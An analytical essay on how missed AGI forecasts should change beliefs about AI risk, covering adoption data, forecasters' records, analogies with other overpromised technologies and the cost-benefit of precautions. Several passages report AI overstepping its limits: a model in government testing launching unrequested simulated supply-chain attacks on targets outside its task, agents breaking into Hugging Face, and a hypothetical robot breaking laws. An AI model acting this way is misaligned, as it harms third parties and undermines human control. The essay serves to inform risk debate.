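In fields where mistakes are dangerous, safety concerns often limit the adoption of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on statistical methods that are decades old. Complex models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool's inputs included whether a doctor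 had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it could partly rely on a doctor's earlier diagnosis.

Elsewhere, organisations are the bottleneck. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Learning from experience also takes longer in the real world. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't safely let them make millions of mistakes on real roads.

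Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from using it, and much less from developing it. Before a company gives a system an important job, it will want to see the system do unimportant jobs well. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will switch it off and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

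They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. But they deny that capable systems must also gain enough power to cause a catastrophe, because companies can give a system access only to what it needs, monitor its actions and install automatic cut-offs, as already happens with other software and machinery. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI in these ways. This assumes that AI won't be much more capable than people who have AI to help them.

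If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the risk from a powerful AI system is low whenever a laboratory first builds one, so the date doesn't matter very much. A missed forecast should therefore do little to change the mind of anyone who shares their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they found it strange that a disappointing model release had sent new readers to their essay. They predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so a new model's performance neither supports nor refutes their case.

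### What the adoption figures show

An August 2024 survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI. But most of these users used it only occasionally, and it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Their *guide* adds that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Many doctors use AI, but largely for tasks like transcribing notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

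Radiology is a good test because Geoffrey Hinton made a clear prediction about it in 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists, since AI would soon be better at the job, but he has since withdrawn the prediction. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than it had in 2016.

More recent figures show faster adoption but little sign that AI has transformed businesses. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), reported that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

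These numbers are good evidence for the economic half of the argument but much weaker evidence about safety because, as Leicht points out, they don't cover the systems AI companies run internally. A company could use such a system to improve its own AI without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise.

### Objections and replies

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI that improves its own design still couldn't overcome the outside obstacles to building and using powerful systems, such as the need to test them in the real world. But they admit in a footnote to the *guide* that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. Evidence about self-improvement should therefore affect confidence in their view far more than sales or adoption figures do.

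Another objection concerns who is harmed by mistakes. The writer Rohit Krishnan, in Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, argues that engineers make technology safe as they build it, because nobody would drive a car that occasionally blew up. This is persuasive when a fault harms the customer, but less so when it harms other people. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm, companies have arguably neglected safety, and regulators have been slow to act. They also mention American meatpacking, mining and steamboats, where companies raced to cut corners, and they think well-understood regulation can stop such races. But societies usually learned which rules they needed from accidents, and they can't learn from an accident if nobody recovers from it.

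*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about the labour market of 2035, but argues that a slow change can still be unprecedented and that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. Extra time therefore reduces the risk only if the lessons people learn from early systems still apply to later ones.

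Narayanan and Kapoor object to calculations like the one in the table because, they argue, probabilities of AI catastrophe have no proper foundation. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of similar accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes and no precise model of them. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the uncertainty.

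This is a good reason not to treat 5.7% or 12.1% as measurements, but the calculation can still help us check whether someone's conclusions follow from their beliefs. Anyone who says that a missed date has made us much safer is assuming either that AI is now much less likely to come at all or that a later arrival would be less dangerous. If they have no view on how the danger changes over time, they can't justify the second assumption. A government that cuts its preparations has made the same judgement, even if it doesn't use numbers.

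Some of the disagreement also arises because people enter different events in the table. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* suggests that disputes about AI risk are "secretly still mostly about timelines", even though many sceptics now expect AGI within ten years. If "AGI" means a system that passes some set of tests, it could arrive long before anything capable of taking over, and the conditional risk for its arrival date would be low. The sum should use the arrival dates of systems that could cause the catastrophe in question, whatever people call them.

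### Dangers that don't wait for AGI

Misuse raises a different problem for the idea that slow adoption will protect us. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), agrees that AI's effects on the economy have looked normal so far, with unemployment below 5% and average growth. But he worries much more about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that governments may need to stop companies from releasing some products.

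Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They concede that attackers don't have to go through the slow process organisations follow to adopt new technology. Their case about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society can withstand attacks.

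Kapoor and Narayanan think the history of computer security is encouraging. For years, free tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use them too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the tools to fix flaws first. They acknowledge that there was harm along the way. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds were able to bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, since many of these are poorly defended. They think keeping the best models private would gain a few months at most, because freely available models are only months behind.

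Slow adoption protects workers from sudden automation, but it can also leave defenders exposed for longer. A hospital, for example, may need years to replace old software and train its staff.

The risk sum counts only powerful AI, so it leaves out harm from weaker systems. These systems can do damage during a period marked as empty in the table, and the damage may grow as they improve. We can learn very little about this harm from a missed AGI date, but researchers can measure the relevant abilities directly.

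The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested a version of GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks turned off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task the testers had set, so the result is evidence about control as well as misuse. The attacks were simulated, so the result doesn't show how often they would succeed against real organisations, and ordinary customers get the model with its filters on. However, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 had already shown that AI agents far from AGI in the usual sense can do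 harm outside a test.

The evidence on biology is more reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that people don't get from reading instructions. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial with 153 participants that tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Those who had help from AI did not do significantly better on the main outcome.

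The trial's result is direct evidence against the claim that a chatbot can quickly turn an amateur into a capable biologist, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. In a trial of this size with two equal groups, if half of the unaided group succeeds, about two-thirds of the aided group must succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weaker evidence about the models available at the end of 2026. It didn't test how much AI could help someone who already has laboratory training.

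## Weighing the record of forecasters and of other overpromised technologies

Few people can run a laboratory trial or examine an AI model themselves, so most of us accept part of the case for AI risk because we trust someone who makes it. If that person also promised powerful AI by a date that has now passed, we have reason to trust them less, but this weakens only the beliefs that depended on that trust.

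### Testimony and argument

Suppose a reader can't judge a danger herself, and thinks that about one in ten dangers of its kind is real. An expert warns her about it. She is 90% sure that he is a careful judge, who would warn about 80% of real dangers and 10% of imaginary ones. Otherwise, he is an alarmist who warns about everything. Out of 1,000 such dangers, 100 would be real, and she should expect him to warn about 82 of those and 171 of the 900 imaginary ones. His warning therefore raises her estimate from 10% to 82 in 253, or about 32%.

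Then he badly misses a forecast, and she becomes only 50% sure that he is careful. The same calculation now gives 90 real dangers among 585 warnings, so her estimate falls to 15%. If she stopped trusting him altogether, her estimate would return to 10%, where it was before he spoke. It shouldn't fall further, because someone who warns about everything gives her no evidence either way.

Another reader might have reached 32% by working through the reasons herself. She doesn't have to reassess the expert, because her belief never depended on him. She can check the evidence, such as what happened in the boat race. A missed date should change her mind only if it counts against one of the premises.

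Most people's beliefs about AI risk rest partly on argument and partly on testimony. Hardly anyone can check how difficult it would be to control a system much more capable than today's, and the probabilities people give for catastrophe are largely personal judgement. Beliefs about when such a system will arrive usually depend most on testimony, since company heads often base their forecasts on models that outsiders haven't seen. A missed forecast can also be a reason to reread the same forecaster's arguments, in case they contain a similar mistake.

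Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, suggest a test that helps readers separate a prediction's argument from the person making it. Readers ask whether the prediction would seem more or less convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If it would, they are relying on the person and not just the argument.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and a leading advocate of the case for AI risk, says that the case "isn't about imminence", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. The argument doesn't depend on imminence, but some of his audience may have accepted it because eminent people sounded alarmed about the next few years. Those listeners should now be less sure of it, even if Russell has no reason to be.

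### Sellers, critics and people who are both

A chief executive who promises AGI by 2027 and doesn't deliver it damages his credibility about dates. He also had a motive to be optimistic, since the promise helped him raise money. None of this counts against a professor who warned about loss of control without giving a date.

Dario Amodei is harder to judge because he promises powerful AI, sells it and warns about it. If his predicted dates for powerful AI are wrong, people should discount his later dates and any warning that depends on them. But when his company publishes a test in which its model misbehaved, outsiders can examine the test and only need to trust that the company reported it honestly.

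Some critics go further and call the warnings marketing. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and therefore like a good investment. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), Marcus wrote that people who announced that AGI was imminent had given language-model companies "essentially free publicity". He thinks they also helped persuade the White House that the technology was vital to the nation's survival. Warnings about far-off catastrophe also drew attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography.

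Marcus is describing the effect of the warnings, though, and he says that most of these people meant well and wanted to slow AI down. A warning can help a company's sales against the wishes of the person who gave it, and it can still be true. If a drug company exaggerates a disease to sell the cure, doctors still have to find out how dangerous the disease is.

Companies more often play down the dangers of their own products and emphasize those of their rivals'. In the late 1880s, Thomas Edison warned Americans that alternating current, which his competitors sold, could electrocute them. AI companies may have an unusual motive to warn about their own products, because strict rules could shut out smaller firms that can't afford to comply. Vague warnings also cost them nothing. A warning is more convincing when the company loses money by it, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

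The charge that warnings about AI are marketing doesn't fit the many people who give them without a product to sell. Russell is a professor, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Leaving a company doesn't always end the conflict of interest. Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety when he resigned in May 2024, and he soon joined its competitor Anthropic. Independent critics may also depend on grants, book sales or a reputation for having seen the danger first. These interests are reasons to rely less on anyone's word, including that of sceptics with companies of their own, such as Yann LeCun, but they don't help us decide whether an argument is sound.

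### The early promises

I. J. Good, whose idea of a machine that designs better machines is the root of the risk case, was a poor judge of dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which meant about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years. Muehlhauser (2016) collected these forecasts and many others for Open Philanthropy to find out what the history of AI optimism should teach later forecasters. By 1990, people who had accepted Good's idea because he was a brilliant wartime codebreaker had reason to doubt it, though people could still accept it if they had done so because the reasoning seemed sound.

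Some of the famous early promises were milder than people remember. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and solving some kinds of unfamiliar problems, so he may not have meant that AI would match people at everything. He was still much too optimistic. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, thirty years after that deadline.

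In a still more famous prediction, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as saying in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years. Minsky may never have said this. He denied it vehemently and later called the quotation "made up". Another researcher said that the article contained many imaginary quotations, and the article also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. But Minsky did write in 1967, wrongly, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

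These men also weren't typical of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reports that people who make public predictions give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. A history that relies on quotable statements will therefore make the field look more optimistic than it was.

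In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the British government. He argued that its results fell far short of researchers' promises, largely because methods that worked on small problems failed as the number of possibilities grew. The government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. Lighthill was right about the programs of his day, but he couldn't rule out methods that didn't work yet, such as the neural networks that later revived. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts even discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility.

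The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made many of the same criticisms in 1965. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be unimpressive but found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Most AI researchers ignored or misrepresented it. A layperson in 1965 who went by reputation would probably have believed the computer scientists over a philosopher, and might have done better by checking the arguments. Muehlhauser admits he can't be sure he would have been persuaded at the time, or would have read the report at all.

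Muehlhauser thinks the AI boom of the 1980s, which people often count as a second failed promise of thinking machines, was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow job. One of them saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by helping to configure computer orders, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. A search found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and none had much to do with expert systems. The bust that followed the boom is good evidence that investors can overpay for useful software, but much weaker evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, because hardly anyone had made one.

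### What studies of the forecasts found

Armstrong and Sotala examined a collection of 257 predictions about AI and reduced each of the 95 that dated human-level AI to a single year. More than a third of those dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction, which is near enough to sound exciting but too far off for a wrong forecast to embarrass the forecaster soon. They found no support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

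Armstrong and Sotala also explained why experts might be bad at predicting when AGI will arrive. People become good forecasters when they make similar judgements repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who forecasts AGI usually has to wait decades to find out. Predictions are more reliable when the remaining work is what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", meaning a known amount of effort, than when it needs a new idea. People who base their forecasts only on faster computers assume that no new idea is needed, often without defending that assumption.

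Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predicted dates were indistinguishable from everyone else's, rested on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they misread a column that apparently recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so the expert and non-expert groups both included Ray Kurzweil, Good and three others. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by profession, 54% of those made by people working on AGI were for dates 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those made by other AI researchers. Part of the reason may be that people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it. If so, agreement among the people trying to build it is weaker evidence than it seems.

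Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked similar to the full set, and suggested that recent forecasts probably shared the old errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that the failures can't be a fair sample, because short forecasts are the first to fail. In this simplified example, somebody makes a 10-year, a 20-year and a 30-year forecast in each of three years, and AI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2010.

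| Year of the forecasts | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 1990 | Failed | Failed | Still open |
| 2000 | Failed | Still open | Still open |

Three of the six failures were 10-year forecasts, although these made up only a third of all the forecasts. Someone who studied just the failures would think forecasters had been more optimistic than they were.

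AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about the same number of years away, even though the world had changed a lot. This may mean that forecasters weren't using new information. But someone who thinks AI has roughly the same chance of arriving each year could also reasonably keep predicting that it is about twenty years away.

The part of Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that still holds is their advice to be much less certain of any date for AGI, which applies to late dates as well as early ones. A sceptic who is sure that AGI won't arrive before 2060 has had just as little feedback as an enthusiast who is sure it will arrive by 2030.

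### Errors in the other direction

More recently, forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given that result a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that across four AI tests, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

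The pattern continued in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2025. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a very hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The test's problems change over time, so later scores may be lower. A reader also pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved three, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest.

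A reader can't correct every forecast by moving it in the same direction. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected too much progress in climate technology. Their median forecasts for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 were 32 to 60 times too high. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* found that AI had advanced faster than experts predicted in writing text and code, but slower in robotics and playing games. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in 2025 forecasters were about right on test scores, too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care.

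A forecaster can also underestimate AI's test scores while overestimating how soon it will do people's jobs, since a job involves much that no test covers. The experts' recent errors are therefore a good reason to doubt confident claims that AI has stalled, but they don't show that forecasts of AGI by 2030 are right.

Tournament participants who did better on the short-term questions were about as worried about catastrophe by 2100 as those who did worse, with all correlations close to zero. Only 38 of the 172 questions had been settled, so the later ones may reveal a connection. For now, these results don't support believing or dismissing a warning based on how well the forecaster predicted something like a test score.

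### Crying wolf

In the fable, a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when a wolf does appear. The villagers had only his word to go on, and they were right to trust it less each time. But they were wrong to treat his unreliability as evidence that the sheep were safe.

Critics of AI safety often point to past panics, such as those about overpopulation and global cooling. Scott Alexander replied in 2024 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that people had also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. He argued that anyone who uses past panics as a guide must first show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubted that anybody had done so.

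Alexander also considered whether each example of a false alarm might be weak evidence. He compared citing one to arguing that Russia will beat Ukraine because it has good tanks. If two fairly evenly matched armies differ in a hundred ways, Russia is bound to be ahead in some of them, and someone who wants Russia to win will pick one of those. An example chosen at random would be some evidence, but an advocate looking for a false alarm will find one whether false alarms are common or rare.

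Alexander then admitted that his own side does the same thing. Russell likes to tell the story of Rutherford and Szilard, and Alexander had found it a useful warning against overconfidence. The story can show how an expert goes wrong, but it doesn't show how often experts do, so by Alexander's own standard it should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether superintelligence is possible.

Alexander's reply is weaker when the same people have repeatedly raised alarms about the same thing, because their record then matters. How much it counts against them depends on how strong their claims were. Suppose someone warns before each of ten new AI models that it has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If the warnings are accurate and the risks are independent, there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten models causes one. If the person had said 50% each time, the chance of ten quiet releases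 would be only 0.1%, and nobody should listen to the eleventh warning. People can want precautions against a disaster they consider unlikely, though critics often treat a request for precautions as a prediction of disaster.

Some alarms also look false because people acted on them. Before 2000, programmers spent years fixing software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people decided that the "millennium bug" had never been a serious problem. But countries that had done far less to prepare also had few problems, so the warnings were probably exaggerated as well. Warnings of human extinction are even harder to judge by their outcomes. Nobody would be left to record one that came true, so every such warning on record has failed, however good or bad the reasons for it.

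Marcus is more worried that after years of premature announcements, the public won't listen when AGI does arrive. He still wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and says that even 10 to 20 years, if we have that long, "is not a lot" of time.

So far, people do not seem to have stopped paying attention to warnings about AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's post in September 2026 passed 100 million views within days, although more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023. Leike's similar post in 2024 had 6.1 million views. In Fortune's view, the political climate had changed more than the argument had. Views don't measure belief, and a bad enough disappointment could still turn the public against the warnings. The size of the response to Coxon's post is also not evidence of whether he is right.

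### Three technologies that arrived late or not yet

Other technologies have also missed their dates, and their histories show what can happen to the fears attached to them.

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion power station sells electricity. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but the lasers had drawn about a hundred times that output from the grid. ITER, the international reactor in France, was due to start up in 2016 and now plans to begin research in 2034. The most serious fear about fusion had already come true when Bhabha spoke, because the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. The lack of fusion power stations in 1975 didn't mean that fusion was harmless,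 because releasing the energy in an explosion was much easier than controlling it.

Gene therapy treats disease by changing a patient's genes. American doctors began the first approved trial in 1990, and many people expected a cure for cystic fibrosis within about a decade. In 1995 a National Institutes of Health panel complained that researchers and their sponsors were overselling the results. The first gene therapy for an inherited disease reached the American market only in 2017. Such treatments often cost more than $2 million a patient. Doctors can now use them for several rare diseases, including sickle-cell disease, but not yet for cystic fibrosis.

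Scientists had worried from the start that an inserted gene might land in the wrong place and cause cancer. In trials that began around 2000, five of 20 children with a severe immune disorder developed leukaemia, and one died. People had also feared that someone would alter the genes of embryos, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done so. Both harms occurred after the early excitement had faded.

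In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that the public would be able to use self-driving cars within five years, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Arizona in 2020, and by 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Marcus noted that summer that its cars had not yet driven through a winter in Buffalo. Some of the harm people feared happened during testing, when one of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. The feared loss of millions of driving jobs depends on cheap driverless vehicles being everywhere, so it has been delayed along with them.

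How much a delay should weaken each fear depends on how developed the technology must be to cause the harm. A weapon may require less development than a power station, a dangerous experiment may require only a laboratory, and mass unemployment requires a finished product that many people buy. An AI takeover would require a very capable system, so if that capability arrives later than predicted, the risk of a takeover should too, but misuse requires much less capability.

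### Why the fear of nanotechnology faded

Molecular nanotechnology is the best example of a warning that lost its force. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules one at a time. He calculated that if one assembler copied itself every 1,000 seconds, and each copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours. If assemblers escaped and could live off ordinary matter, they might consume everything alive, a danger that became known as the "grey goo" problem. In 1995 Drexler told *Wired* magazine that he expected the first assembler in 2015. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in the same magazine that some lines of research were too dangerous to pursue.

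No one had built an assembler by the end of 2015, but the fear had already faded by then, for reasons that had little to do with the date. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued from 2001 that such machines could not work because their "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers, and that living cells already contain machinery that builds molecules precisely. Neither could settle the matter with an experiment, but many people came to doubt that the machine was possible, which was the equivalent of the first premise.

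The second premise failed more clearly, because hardly anyone tried to build an assembler. The American government began a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, but most of the money went to new materials, electronics and medicine. "Nanotechnology" came to mean fine particles in products such as sunscreen. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that self-copying machines were on the way, and focused on whether the particles were toxic.

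Drexler himself weakened the part of the argument that had frightened people. In a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, he explained that a molecular factory wouldn't need machines that could roam and copy themselves. Fixed equipment would be simpler and more efficient, so grey goo would exist only if somebody created it deliberately.

The case for AI risk would weaken in the same way if researchers found good reasons to think powerful AI was impossible, if companies stopped trying to build it, or if the useful kind turned out to be naturally easy to control. A missed date alone doesn't establish any of these. Nobody ever built even a weak assembler that could escape from its test chamber, whereas AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year and their existing agents have already broken into another company's computers.

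A believer in nanotechnology could answer, with some truth, that nobody has refuted Drexler either. People have explored very few of the possible ways to build assemblers, so the lack of them is only weak evidence that they are impossible. But while nobody is trying to build them, they are unlikely to arrive soon, and governments can reasonably give the danger low priority. If a company began to make real progress, the old warning would deserve attention again.

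### How the choice of cases affects the lesson

We can't use these four technologies to estimate how often late technologies eventually arrive, because all four are famous for being delayed. People rarely call a technology overpromised if it arrived on time, and once a late one works, they forget the doubts and early failures. A list of disappointments drawn from memory will therefore contain too many technologies that never recovered, while a list that starts from today's successes, such as aeroplanes and neural networks, will contain too few.

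People also misremember past fears. If a warning leads to a safety rule and the harm never occurs, the rule becomes routine and people forget that anyone was afraid. They remember foolish warnings as jokes. When a harm does occur, they may remember the warnings as clearer than they were, and a passage in an old article that would otherwise have seemed absurd can look prophetic.

A fair comparison would start with promises and warnings written before anyone knew the outcome. Open Philanthropy tried to check old long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to score and few gave a probability. The 2022 tournament avoids both problems, but its next questions won't be settled until 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which experts thought 9% likely and superforecasters 1%.

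## Deciding what precautions to keep after a missed date

Once a missed date has lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe, governments and funders have to decide which precautions to keep. Precautions that were worth many times their cost are still well worth the money, but even a small drop in the estimate makes a precaution a poor use of money if its benefits barely exceeded its cost.

### When a lower risk changes the decision

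The expected benefit of a precaution is:

chance of catastrophe × share of that chance the precaution removes × loss from a catastrophe

A precaution is worth keeping if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. If a missed date halves the estimated chance of catastrophe and changes nothing else, it also halves the expected benefit. A precaution that was worth ten times its cost is now worth five times its cost, while one that was worth one and a half times its cost is now worth only three-quarters of it. So the only precautions that stop being worth keeping are those whose expected benefit was less than twice their cost.

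If a government values the loss from a catastrophe at $10 trillion and lowers its estimate of the chance of one from 4% to 2%, the expected loss falls from $400 billion to $200 billion. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Precaution | Share of the risk it removes | Cost | Benefit before the miss | Benefit after the miss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting of AI accidents | 0.5% | $0.1bn | $2bn | $1bn | Keep |
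| Independent tests of new models | 1% | $0.5bn | $4bn | $2bn | Keep |
| Research on controlling AI | 2% | $3bn | $8bn | $4bn | Keep |
| Backup controls for power grids | 1% | $2.5bn | $4bn | $2bn | Drop |
| A one-year halt to the largest training runs | 10% | $30bn | $40bn | $20bn | Drop |

The halt removes far more of the risk than any other precaution in the table, and the government drops it only because it is expensive. If the government valued the loss at $100 trillion, which is not an excessive figure for human extinction, the halt would be worth more than six times its cost even after the missed date.

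Two adjustments could justify keeping the grid controls. First, if the controls also prevent $1 billion in losses from ordinary power cuts, that benefit doesn't depend on AI and doesn't shrink, so the total benefit is $3 billion against a cost of $2.5 billion. Second, only future spending counts. If the government has already spent $1 billion on the controls, finishing them costs $1.5 billion and provides $2 billion of protection.

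Governments can also shrink a programme instead of ending it. Suppose each doubling of a research budget removes another 1% of the original risk, and that before the missed date this was worth $4 billion. Going from $3 billion to $6 billion was then worthwhile. If the miss halves the estimated risk, a doubling is worth only $2 billion. Going from $3 billion to $6 billion no longer pays, but going from $1.5 billion to $3 billion does, so the sensible budget also halves.

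Many misses should change the risk estimate by much less than half. In the example based on Carlsmith's figures, a great disappointment cut the total risk from 5% to about 4.2%, which would rule out only precautions whose benefits had been worth less than about 1.2 times their cost. But someone whose estimated chance of powerful AI in the next five years fell from 50% to 12% should keep measures that help only in those years if their benefits had been worth more than four times their cost. Each precaution should therefore be judged by the change in risk over the period it covers. If a reader's estimate of the short-run chance rises after a quiet few years, as it can on Kokotajlo's forecast, emergency measures become more worthwhile.

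### Mosca's inequality

A precaution can be worth taking without being urgent. Whether it can wait depends on its lead time, which is how long it takes to prepare. Cryptographers have a simple rule for this because they have to guard against a machine nobody has built yet, a quantum computer that can break widely used encryption.

Banks, websites and governments protect their messages with public-key encryption, which relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. More than thirty years later, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the White House budget office, described such a computer as "not yet known to exist", though it might come in the next decade. Encrypted messages sent today are already at risk,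 because spies can copy them now and read them once they have such a computer.

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep long-term secrets should therefore change earliest. His rule uses three lengths of time:

- x is how long the information must stay secret.
- y is how long it takes to move to encryption that a quantum computer can't break.
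- z is how long it will be before a quantum computer can break the present kind.

If x + y > z, it is time to act.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years and the hospital needs 8 years to change its systems. If the quantum computer is 15 years away, the hospital is already late, because records it sends in the eighth year, just before the change is complete, must stay secret until the eighteenth. If the computer arrives two years later than expected, the hospital is still late. If it arrives five years later, the hospital has only two years of slack.

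Nobody knows z, so an organisation has to estimate how likely z is to be shorter than x + y. In 2015 Mosca guessed that a quantum computer had a one in seven chance of breaking a standard form of public-key encryption by 2026, and a 50% chance by 2031. If 2026 ends without such a computer and he changes nothing else, the chance by 2031 falls to about 42%. An organisation that would be in trouble if the computer came by 2031 should be slightly less worried, but should keep changing its systems.

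### Setting deadlines for an unknown date

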